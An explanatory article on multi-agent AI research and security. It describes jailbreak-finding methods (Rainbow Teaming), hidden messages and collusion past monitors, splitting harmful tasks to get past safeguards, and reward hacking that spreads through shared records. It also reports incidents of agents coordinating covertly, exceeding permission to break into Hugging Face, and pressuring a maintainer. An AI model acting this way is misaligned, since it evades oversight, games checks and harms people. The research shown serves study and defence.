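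Ten games is a very small sample, and one more or one fewer win would have changed the human teams' 40% by ten points. Replaying old games also put the models at a disadvantage, because Alice's hints were fixed and she could not adjust to the model. In the original games, she could see how her partner had misread her and change her style.

### What does Eve know?

Lupu and colleagues also adapted two classic experiments on children. In one, a child opens a sweet box, finds pencils inside, and has to say what another child would expect to find there. Young children often answer "pencils". In the Decrypto version, the researchers asked Eve for her best guess at the keywords. Separately, they told her the keywords and asked what she had believed before, or what a second eavesdropper would believe.

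Most models passed an easy version, in which any answer except the true keywords counted. None scored above 10% on the hard version, in which the model had to reproduce all four words of its own earlier guess. A model could fail the hard version because its guesses varied, even if it understood that Eve doesn't know the answer.

The other experiment gives clearer evidence of a failure. After Alice had chosen her hints, the researchers asked her to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed right on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted a correct guess on nearly every turn. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve had nothing to base a guess on, and even when the prompt stressed that Eve did not know the keywords. If Alice expected Eve to succeed, she should have chosen different hints.

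Lupu and colleagues concluded that the newest reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were significantly worse at some of these tasks than older models. The comparison was mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which was released only months before the reasoning models and was less accurate than they were at predicting Eve's actual guess. Accuracy is a poor guide here, though, because a model that always predicts Eve will be right will be correct on about half of all turns without considering her position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, overstates the result by describing reasoning models as worse at Decrypto generally, when Claude with extended thinking was the best model in both roles of the game itself.

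The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and there appear to be no published Decrypto scores for the leading models of late 2026. The conference version, also called *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, still reports that models lag behind people on key measures, and compares their gaps in theory of mind to those of children under five. The survey repeats the 2025 results, which describe models that newer ones have since overtaken on most other tests.

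*Beneath the Surface* (2026) is the closest to an update. It tested six later models on a different clue-giving game, in which players hint at a point on a scale. GPT-5-mini won 66% of its games, GPT-5 won 57% and Gemini 2.5 Flash won 31%. The six win rates average 50%, as they would if the models played only one another, so the rates can be used to rank the models but not to compare them with people.

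Decrypto continues the work on Hanabi. Like Hanabi, it has hidden information, limited hints and partners who may not think alike, and Lupu and colleagues cite other-play, off-belief learning and SMACv2. They hope the benchmark will lead to models with better social behaviour, but they do not present it as safety research. Their funding included a Quebec doctoral scholarship and a British grant that the European Research Council had originally selected.

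### From StarCraft maps to test prompts

Mikayel Samvelyan, the first author of SMAC, moved to a subject that is unmistakably about safety. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, developed an automatic way to find prompts that lead a language model to give harmful answers, so that developers can find weaknesses and train them away. Earlier automatic methods tended to find many versions of the same trick. This one searches for variety as well as effect:

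1. The researchers set up a grid, with ten types of risk along one side and ten styles of prompt along the other. Each of the 100 squares holds one prompt.
2. The program picks a stored prompt and a different square. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that square.
3. The model under test answers the new prompt.
4. Another language model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the square. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the less safe answer.

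A prompt that works in one square often needs only small changes to work in another, so each discovery helps with the next. The search did better than both a version that started afresh each time and one that improved each square separately.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against two small Llama models, and about 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search had selected these prompts for success, so the figures don't show how often a random attack would work. GPT-4 did the grading and agreed with human graders on 81% of a sample, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. When Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model on the prompts they had found, it resisted new attacks much better and lost none of its general ability.

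*Rainbow Teaming* has no team of learning agents and no shared reward. Its clearest link with the StarCraft work is a concern about narrow tests. SMACv2, which Samvelyan helped write, had shown that agents could win by memorising when battles varied too little, and *Rainbow Teaming* makes variety one of the goals of its search. The method is not specific to safety, since the researchers also used it to find questions that models answer wrongly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) includes it in a longer study under the broader label of robustness.

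*Rainbow Teaming* shows researchers from the same network moving into safety, mostly while working for Meta, which had its own models to test, rather than an Oxford lab turning to safety. Nine of the 12 authors listed Meta as an affiliation and four listed University College London, with Samvelyan listing both. Only Foerster and Andrei Lupu listed Oxford, and Lupu also listed Meta.

### Making the models better

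Language models also drew some of the same people into work that mainly aims to make models more capable. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained three language models to solve problems as a team. The first writes an answer, the second criticises it, and the third writes a corrected version. Torr and Schroeder de Witt were co-authors, and Chandler Smith worked at the Cooperative AI Foundation.

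The difficulty is an old one from MARL. The team learns only whether its final answer was right, so it has to work out which member deserves the credit. COMA had tackled the same problem with StarCraft soldiers. MALT deals with it by trying many combinations:

1. For each training question, the first model writes three answers. The second writes three criticisms of each answer, and the third writes three corrections for each criticism. This gives 27 final answers.
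2. Each final answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A criticism scores the average of the three corrections that follow it. If two of them are right, it scores 2/3.
4. A first answer scores the average of its three criticisms. A wrong first answer can therefore score well if the other models usually repair it.
5. Anything above 1/2 counts as a good example. All three models learn to imitate their good examples, and the second and third also learn from pairs of good and bad ones.

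All three models started as copies of Llama 3.1 8B and were then trained separately. Motwani and colleagues admitted that a single model could in principle do the whole job. They argued that splitting it up gives each model a smaller task, and cited a 2020 paper by Schroeder de Witt and others on the StarCraft benchmark as one precedent.

These are the percentages of correct answers. "Voting" means running the system three times and taking the most common answer:

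| Test | One untrained model | Three untrained models, voting | MALT, no voting | MALT, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 49.5 | 53.5 | 52.25 | 57.25 |
| School mathematics | 84.25 | 87 | 83.5 | 90.5 |
| Common sense | 74.5 | 79 | 77.5 | 81.5 |

The headline gain of about 16% in competition mathematics is measured from the first column to the last. Part of it comes from voting and from using three models instead of one. Compared with three untrained models that also vote, the training added between 2.5 and 3.75 points, and results varied by a few points from run to run. Without voting, MALT did slightly worse than a single untrained model on school mathematics. The training seems to help, but by less than the headline figure.

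Motwani and colleagues make the case for safety in one paragraph at the end of their paper. They argue that a team of small, trusted models might become good enough to supervise a stronger, untrusted model, and that the critic could learn to look for unsafe answers instead of wrong ones. These are reasonable ideas for later work, but the main experiments measured only accuracy.

In a second project, *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained one small model, rather than a team, to handle longer reasoning. They joined school mathematics problems into chains. The answer to a question about babysitting wages, for example, might become the price in the next question, about saving for a wallet. The model was rewarded only for the last answer, and the chains grew from one problem to five during training.

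Before this training, the model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains (0.8279²), but it solved 35%. Keeping track of earlier results is evidently a separate skill. The training raised the model's score on two-problem chains to 58.5%, and its score on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training on the same chain lengths in random order brought no such improvement on long chains. Motwani and colleagues presented the method as an efficient way to extend reinforcement learning to long problems using existing data.

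Sumeet Motwani, Torr and Schroeder de Witt co-wrote both papers and *Foundational Challenges*, which had warned that many abilities of language models are useful for harm as well as good. On its University of Oxford page, Schroeder de Witt's lab, OWL, defends working on both capabilities and safety. It says it builds selected capabilities, including multi-agent and long-horizon reasoning, to understand risks and to test its safety tools against them. This defense has some merit, because a lab can't test whether a monitor can follow a long chain of reasoning without a model that can produce one. The models in these two projects were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer in the main experiments, so they were unlikely to be dangerous themselves.

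But the methods are public, and Motwani and colleagues say that MALT could be used on any frontier model. A company that wants better reasoning can use it without building the safety critic. The safety critic would also be harder to train than the mathematics version. MALT learns which criticisms are useful by checking final answers against known solutions, which are supplied with school mathematics questions. To train a safety critic the same way, someone would first have to decide reliably which final answers were safe.

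## What is multi-agent security, and what did it take from the earlier work?

In MALT, one group of researchers trained all three models, and none had an incentive to mislead the others. Multi-agent security, the study of threats that arise or grow through interaction between AI agents, does not assume either condition. Its main promoter at Oxford is Christian Schroeder de Witt, who co-wrote MALT and, five years earlier, the StarCraft benchmark SMAC.

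### From cooperation to hidden messages

Schroeder de Witt wrote his doctorate on coordination and communication between learning agents, supervised by Torr and Whiteson. He then worked as a postdoc in FLAIR and in Torr's group, according to the Foresight Institute, and began studying hidden messages and attacks that are hard to notice. He now heads OWL, a lab that aims for "technical assurance", as the University of Oxford page calls it. This means auditable evidence that an AI system will stay within set bounds, even when someone is trying to subvert it.

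Multi-agent security and the earlier work on MARL both deal with how much one agent can tell another through its behaviour. Agents in MARL experiments often have no separate channel for messages, so they have to communicate through their actions. A driver does this by braking early to show a pedestrian that it is safe to cross, which slows the driver down a little. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, a 2022 paper by Samuel Sokota, Schroeder de Witt, Foerster, Whiteson and others, studied the general form of this trade-off, in which one agent knows something that its partner doesn't and has to convey it through its actions while still doing its task well.

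If the agent manages this without doing the task any worse, an outsider sees only an agent doing its job, which is also what someone passing on a secret would want. Steganography is the practice of hiding that a message exists. According to the Oxford Witt Lab project list, Sokota and Schroeder de Witt were joint first authors of a 2023 paper on it, and Foerster was a co-author. That paper uses the same mathematical tool as the 2022 paper. In principle, a hidden channel of this kind can be undetectable, even to someone who reads everything the agents write.

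In 2024 Schroeder de Witt, Sumeet Motwani, Torr, Lewis Hammond and others published a paper on secret collusion between AI agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports its main finding, that language models could sometimes pass hidden information while an equally capable model watched, and that larger models were better at it. The mathematics had come from research on cooperation, where it hardly matters to the agents whether an outsider notices their messages. The researchers now took the point of view of the person supervising the agents, to whom it matters a great deal.

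This line of work began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the boom in language models did not start it but did give it an obvious application.

Some of the change is only in the labelling. The lab's list of student projects puts six papers under the heading "Undetectable Threats", and one of them is a 2019 MARL paper by Schroeder de Witt, Foerster, Whiteson and others. It is about teamwork rather than threats, and studies how cooperating agents can coordinate using common knowledge (facts that every agent knows, knows the others know, and so on). It is still relevant to the heading, because when agents coordinate without exchanging messages, a supervisor has nothing to read.

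### A workshop and an agenda

The name "multi-agent security" dates from a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop was scheduled for 16 December 2023 in New Orleans (Mehta, 2023). Its six organisers, including Schroeder de Witt and Milani, called it *Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety*, which tied the field to safety from the start. According to the workshop's website, researchers in computer security, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to exchange ideas. The website also described security as "the foundation of cooperation" among agents, people, institutions and nations, which connected the field with Cooperative AI.

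The programme drew on research about learning in games. One contributed talk came from a group that included Chris Lu and Timon Willi, who are listed first on the M-FOS paper on opponent shaping. Hammond previewed a report on multi-agent risks. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerabilities in Superhuman AI*, Gleave described how a simple hostile strategy could beat Go programs stronger than any human player. Whereas an unfamiliar Hanabi partner can make a self-play agent fail by accident, Gleave's result showed that an opponent can deliberately cause a much stronger program to fail.

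Schroeder de Witt published the first version of *Open Challenges* alone in May 2025. The expanded version has 24 authors, from universities, companies and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. That version defines multi-agent security as covering threats and defences, but also the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, the design of safe ways for agents to interact, and agents' interfaces with people and institutions.

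The central claim of multi-agent security, similar to one in *Foundational Challenges*, is that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. *Open Challenges* supports this with a 2024 experiment in which researchers combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that had lost its safeguards. Either model alone produced insecure code on request less than 3% of the time, but together they did so 43% of the time.

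*Open Challenges* sorts the threats into ten classes:

| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Private or false information spreads as agents summarise and pass on one another's work |
| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents coordinate secretly, or leak data in ordinary-looking messages |
| Exploitation | Agents live off others' efforts or pressure them into bad terms |
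| Swarm attacks | Many weak agents together overwhelm a target |
| Heterogeneous attacks | Someone divides a harmful task among agents with different abilities and safeguards |
| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or manipulate the systems that monitor them |
| Cascade attacks | One failure spreads through a network |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Self-interested agents escalate a dispute or ruin a shared resource |
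| Physical attacks | One compromised robot misleads a whole fleet |
| Sociotechnical threats | Many agents manipulate people, for example by seeming to agree independently |

Several of these problems can arise without an attacker. Two trading programs could start a price war, or two heating controllers could push a building's temperature in opposite directions, even though each does exactly what its owner asked.

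The research agenda covers six kinds of defence: designing environments that leave less room for harm, tracking where information came from, secure rules for exchanging messages, monitoring, containment, and working out afterwards who was responsible. One example is a set of filters for an assistant that plans holidays by talking to other companies' agents. The filters turn free-form messages into a fixed format, hold back personal details the task doesn't need, and check each proposed action. In the tests that *Open Challenges* describes, they cut the rate of private data leaks from 70% to under 2%, and the rate of attacks that deleted calendar entries from 45% to zero.

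The agenda puts so much weight on design because agents can send each other undetectable messages. A supervisor who can't count on spotting collusion can still limit what colluding agents could do, for instance by restricting which accounts they can use or how much they can spend.

### What suspicion costs

An agent that questions every message from other agents will be hard to corrupt but also hard to work with. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. Schroeder de Witt was one of the seven authors.

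They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents. A malicious instruction reached one agent and could spread to the others through their normal messages. If it spread far enough, the agents might set off an explosion. The researchers tested two kinds of defence, each in two versions:

- General safety instructions told the agents to be careful.
- "Vaccines" gave each agent a false memory of having dealt safely with a malicious instruction. In the passive version, the agent remembered refusing. In the active version, it also remembered warning its colleagues.

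To measure cooperation, the researchers sent the agents requests that were unusual but harmless, and counted how many they accepted. An agent that refuses everything strange would do well on security and badly here. *Open Challenges* gives these results for the vaccines:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
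| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine cut the share of runs that ended in an explosion from 23.3% to 10%, and the vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation. Peigné and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their defences tended to reduce collaboration. *Open Challenges* says in one place that the vaccines were better than instructions at preserving both security and helpfulness, and in another that both kinds of defence reduced cooperation. The first description fits the table better, which suggests that the general instructions caused most of the loss of cooperation. Telling agents to be careful may make them wary of anything unusual, while an example of a malicious request may help them distinguish such requests from harmless ones.

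The phrase "security tax" has caught on anyway. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses it for the general observation that stronger controls make agents work together less well.

*Open Challenges* also describes a defence that much more clearly harmed the agents' work. To disrupt hidden messages, researchers had a program reword everything that a team of software-writing agents said to one another. They asked the team to build five small games, ten times each. Without rewording, 15 of the 50 attempts succeeded fully and 16 failed. With simple rewording, 4 succeeded and 30 failed. Rewording that took account of the context did no better, with 3 successes and 33 failures, and some capacity for hidden messages remained. Honest agents evidently rely on exact wording too, and some defences reduce performance more than others.

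### Safe agents in unsafe teams

How a designer divides work among agents can affect security, even without added defences. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, including Schroeder de Witt, tested this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026). They gave three existing sets of harmful requests, covering web browsing, desktop computer use and programming, to a single agent and to teams arranged in different ways. They also measured how well each arrangement did on ordinary tasks.

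The main arrangements had four specialists each. In a star, a coordinator gives each specialist small jobs, such as clicking or filling in a form. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a mesh, the agents talk directly and all see the whole task. These are the percentages of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed:

| Arrangement | Browser, harmful | Browser, ordinary | Programming, harmful | Programming, ordinary |
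|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 92.9 | 9.4 | 58.0 |
| Star | 31.0 | 97.6 | 17.5 | 48.0 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 95.2 | 42.5 | 56.0 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 81.0 | 20.6 | 54.0 |

In the browser, the star was the best team at ordinary work but also the most likely to carry out harmful tasks. A star with only two specialists completed even more of them, at 38%. Hagag and colleagues think the coordinator divides a request into steps without judging it, so the specialists see only harmless-looking steps. An agent told to click a button has little chance of noticing that the click completes a fraud. In the mesh, any agent could recognise the harmful request and refuse.

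No arrangement was safest everywhere. The chain was the least safe for programming, perhaps because a harmful request that has already passed through a design stage looks like a normal specification. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, also finds that the same arrangement can raise or lower risk, depending on the models, the roles and what people want to protect. Small differences in the table mean little, because other language models graded the results. After a first round of corrections, the researchers checked a tenth of the logs, disagreed with 7% of the grades in them and changed those grades.

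Newer models did much better. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, and none of the harmful programming tasks when the researchers varied the agents' roles. In two models with weaker safety training, the completion rate for harmful browser tasks rose when two specialists shared the work, from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The headline result therefore describes older or less carefully trained models, which many companies still use because they are cheap.

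Security and cooperation did not always conflict. When Hagag and colleagues let the agents in the browser mesh see one another's full history, their success on ordinary tasks rose from 81% to 97.6%, while harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%.

### Old problems with an enemy inside

Multi-agent security took partial observation from MARL almost unchanged. In a Dec-POMDP, an agent's limited view makes it harder for the team to succeed, whereas in the browser experiment, the specialists' narrow view made it easier for the team to succeed at something it should have refused. Sharing more information consistently improved security in only one of the six combinations of task and arrangement that Hagag and colleagues tried, although it often helps a StarCraft team.

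Multi-agent security also took the problem of assigning credit from the earlier work. COMA assigned credit among StarCraft units by comparing what happened with what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. *Open Challenges* cites COMA and calls for a similar way to assign blame. But COMA assumes that the agents share a goal and take part honestly, while a guilty agent has good reason to hide what it did.

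The new field also has its own version of SMAC, called *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Hagag, Anderson and colleagues complain that most researchers test one defence against one kind of attack in an environment they built themselves, so nobody can compare the results. Samvelyan and colleagues made the same complaint about MARL in 2019. ORBIT provides shared tasks in browsing, programming, desktop work, customer service and dividing up resources. A researcher can change the attack, the defence or the arrangement of the team and keep everything else fixed. ORBIT has two main scores, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the team still completes, whereas SMAC has a single win rate.

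In the first results, two defences that check each action cut the success of a single compromised agent by 60 percentage points in a programming task. They gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded, and none of the four defences worked against every threat the researchers tried. ORBIT shares a weakness with SMAC, whose enemies followed a fixed script. ORBIT's attacks follow fixed templates, so a defence could do well by fitting those templates and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

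The main addition is that an attack may come from a teammate, or through a teammate's message. In the StarCraft work, the enemy was the opposing team, and agents could trust their teammates completely because one process had trained them all. In multi-agent security, the agents may belong to different owners and join or leave an open network at any time, so there may be no single trainer who could fix the problem. Cryptography, which the StarCraft teams didn't need, came in for the same reason. When a company's agent receives an instruction from a stranger's agent, the company needs some way to check who sent it, such as a digital signature.

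### Is it just computer security?

A sceptic could say that this is ordinary computer security under a new name. Worms spread through networks decades ago, and a swarm attack resembles the old trick of flooding a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked machines. Many defences are familiar too, such as giving each program only the access it needs.

*Open Challenges* accepts that the field builds on this older work, but argues that language-model agents break the older methods' assumptions. Established methods let a network reach agreement even when some of its members lie, but they rely on messages with a fixed format and meaning, which agents talking in ordinary language don't have. Conventional software can also keep commands separate from data. An email program displays "forward this to everyone" without obeying it, but a language model reads the email and its owner's instructions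 as the same kind of text. Finally, some of the harm can occur without an intruder, so keeping intruders out would not prevent it.

The browser experiment is good evidence for this reply. The user made a request, and each specialist had permission to click and type. Nobody stole a password or broke into anything, so a system that checked only permissions would have allowed every step.

Hagag and colleagues acknowledge in *ORBIT* that research on security among multiple software agents is older than language models, and cite work on trust, reputation and faulty members going back to 1982. Only its application to agents that reason and negotiate in free-form language is new. *Open Challenges* also defines the field very broadly, to include anything that can affect a society of agents or be affected by it, even political choices between social welfare and economic growth. Dafoe and colleagues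 had worried that the name "Cooperative AI" might come to cover too much, and "multi-agent security" runs the same risk.

The agenda was also meant to describe threats before they became common, which made it hard to test at first. Some of those threats have since occurred. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that got around Claude's safeguards by having one copy divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for others, much as the star did in the browser experiment. The foundation has an interest in showing that such warnings were right, because its own report was one of them, but Anthropic had itself disclosed the case. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs by leaving material in public code repositories.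 A monitor that read only the agents' direct messages would have missed this coordination.

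## Does the new work bear on catastrophic risk?

In November 2020, a month before the Cooperative AI agenda appeared, Andrew Critch scored ten areas of AI research by how much they might help with existential safety, his term for preventing human extinction or something equally bad. He gave MARL 2 out of 10.

Critch expected companies to use MARL mainly to run fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger society. He saw the most promise in work that gets separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because it might prevent conflicts between AI fleets that harm human bystanders. But he worried that machines that cooperate well might also do so at people's expense and gradually replace them.

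He scored MARL higher, at 6, for its educational value, because researchers who build such systems see for themselves how hard it is to make a group behave well. He gave the field neglect scores of 5 for 2015, 4 for 2020 and a predicted 0 for 2030, meaning that he expected it to grow without encouragement. He doubted that the field would become more "civic-minded" unless arguments like his changed researchers' minds.

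Critch called his scores entirely subjective, and he also gave low scores to fields other than MARL. He gave research on learning people's preferences 1 out of 10, and thought that alignment research in general did little for existential safety because it would speed up the release of powerful systems. By his reasoning, the StarCraft work would be among the less useful kinds of MARL because it used one trainer for the whole team. Opponent shaping is closer to the kind he favoured, although M-FOS, which learned to extort its partner, also illustrates his worry.

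Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, disagreed with Critch's ranking. Christiano argued that AI systems might competently pursue things nobody wants, and that giving developers better control over what their systems try to do would reduce this risk directly. Shah had put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, and he was more optimistic than Critch that governance would deal with the remaining problems. They mainly disagreed with Critch about whether the greater danger comes from individual AI systems or from interactions among many systems and people, and neither made a case for MARL.

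### Three ways for a group to fail

In February 2025, Hammond and 43 co-authors published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* through the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sorted failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. To illustrate it, Sumeet Motwani, working mostly at Berkeley at the time, trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. When the two shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 trials. Copies without this training blocked it in 2 of 40. The swerving robots had the same problem as these language models. Because Motwani trained the models to follow conflicting rules, the experiment is little evidence of how often such failures would happen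 on real roads.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any case in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. They describe a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution limits. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In another 2024 study, AI agents ran eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated their disputes to some degree.

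Collusion is a kind of cooperation that people don't want. When German petrol stations began using price-setting programs in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Unlike the other examples, this one involved real customers. The programs were much simpler than language models, so collusion doesn't require advanced AI.

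Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another needs to know, like the seller of a faulty used car.
- Network effects: small errors spread and grow. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, it gradually lost facts.
- Selection pressures: training or competition favours agents that behave badly.
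- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another in a loop, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or they make threats that they cannot withdraw.
- Emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: the threats that *Open Challenges* later sorted into classes.

### How strongly do the Oxford authors speak of catastrophe?

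Most of the evidence in the 2025 report comes from small experiments. In one, researchers trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that described a way to trick AI graders. The model then used the trick in about 4% of the film reviews it wrote for an AI grader, and in none when the grader appeared to be a person. In the 2024 study of secret collusion, GPT-4 got hidden messages past its monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5.

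Hammond and colleagues wrote that most of the risks they describe had not yet emerged. They treated catastrophic and existential risk as more speculative, and said they preferred concrete examples "at a more modest scale". In the chapter on safety, they warned more strongly that capable, aligned agents with very similar goals could still produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". This theoretical claim sets no upper limit on the harm, and they did not estimate how likely it is.

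The report says on its first page that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, and only four of the 44 give Oxford as an affiliation. The list of who led each section is a better guide to the Oxford authors' views. Foerster led the section on miscoordination, one of the calmest. It predicts that these problems will tend to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and understanding one another, except perhaps in split-second decisions. Schroeder de Witt led the section on security, which warns that a local attack can spread through a network with "catastrophic" results.

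Their other work shows a similar difference. Foerster's warning in the LOLA paper is one sentence long, while Schroeder de Witt mainly studies threats from groups of agents. Hammond goes furthest, having spoken publicly of existential risk. Oxford researchers disagree about this, and Michael Wooldridge, one of Hammond's doctoral supervisors, has publicly doubted that AI poses such a risk.

### Nine agents and a hospital

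By late 2026, researchers had much better evidence about how groups of language-model agents behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same jobs to one Claude agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. One of the nine managed the project and gave each of the others a part of the program to write.

In one job, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

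No program could achieve both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to catch 95% of the cases. The lowest possible average cost of doing so was (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents had to decide how many patients' lives to risk to save money.

Teams usually took more risk than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger model will be safer in a team, or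 that a team will do well on one task because it did well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They used a language model to check the logs for whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. On average across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

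This is a statistical association, and something else about a run might have made its agents both check more and treat more patients. The explanation also worked less well for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Having the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

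### An agent for each person

The nine agents on the sepsis task all served the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could send one another messages and 7% if they couldn't. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

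In another setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. Other agents nearly always sent the relevant request to the assistant that placed the order, but that assistant had the message in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 runs and made the assistant read its messages first, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without any change.

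Communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic with urgent patients and a full calendar, Opus 5 agents that could message one another booked patients successfully 69.5% of the time, compared with 81% for agents that relied on shared notes. Clearer instructions made a bigger difference. The messaging agents reached 95.3% when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. A coordinator without those instructions reached 84.3%.

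Paliskara and colleagues write that such failures "carry a chance of catastrophic risk", citing the 2025 report by Hammond and others. This claim goes further than the report can support, because the report describes ways a catastrophe might happen but doesn't measure how likely one is. The results from Paliskara and colleagues are about wasted budgets, spoiled group orders and missed appointments, some of which could seriously harm a patient.

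Groups can also fail because their members are too alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares how people and AI agents choose a route after the same warning about other drivers. The agents reacted alike and missed the quieter road. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged journeys of less than an hour, but none of the agents did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents divided jobs between two services more successfully when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Identical reasoning helped the two strangers in the lever game, who needed to make the same choice, but it was a handicap here because the agents needed to make different ones.

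### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report any task they could not complete.

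When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. A later experiment, in which Vaid controlled what the record contained, gives a fairer comparison. Cheating rose from 44% with no accepted cheat on record to 96% with one.

The 44% is surprisingly high, probably because of one sentence in the instructions, which tells agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it. A badly designed check can therefore lead an agent to cheat even without teammates, and seeing a teammate cheat makes this much more likely.

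Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from an honest agent worked better before the record marked the cheat as accepted, when 20% of the warned teammates cheated, compared with 82% afterward.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work. In this experiment, the cheating spread widely but did not persist. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

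About four-fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently. In all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat.

### Groups of agents outside the laboratory

The Cooperative AI Foundation reviewed three incidents in August 2026. One was the espionage campaign that a hacking group divided among copies of Claude. In another, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents coordinated without permission, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. In the third, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code.

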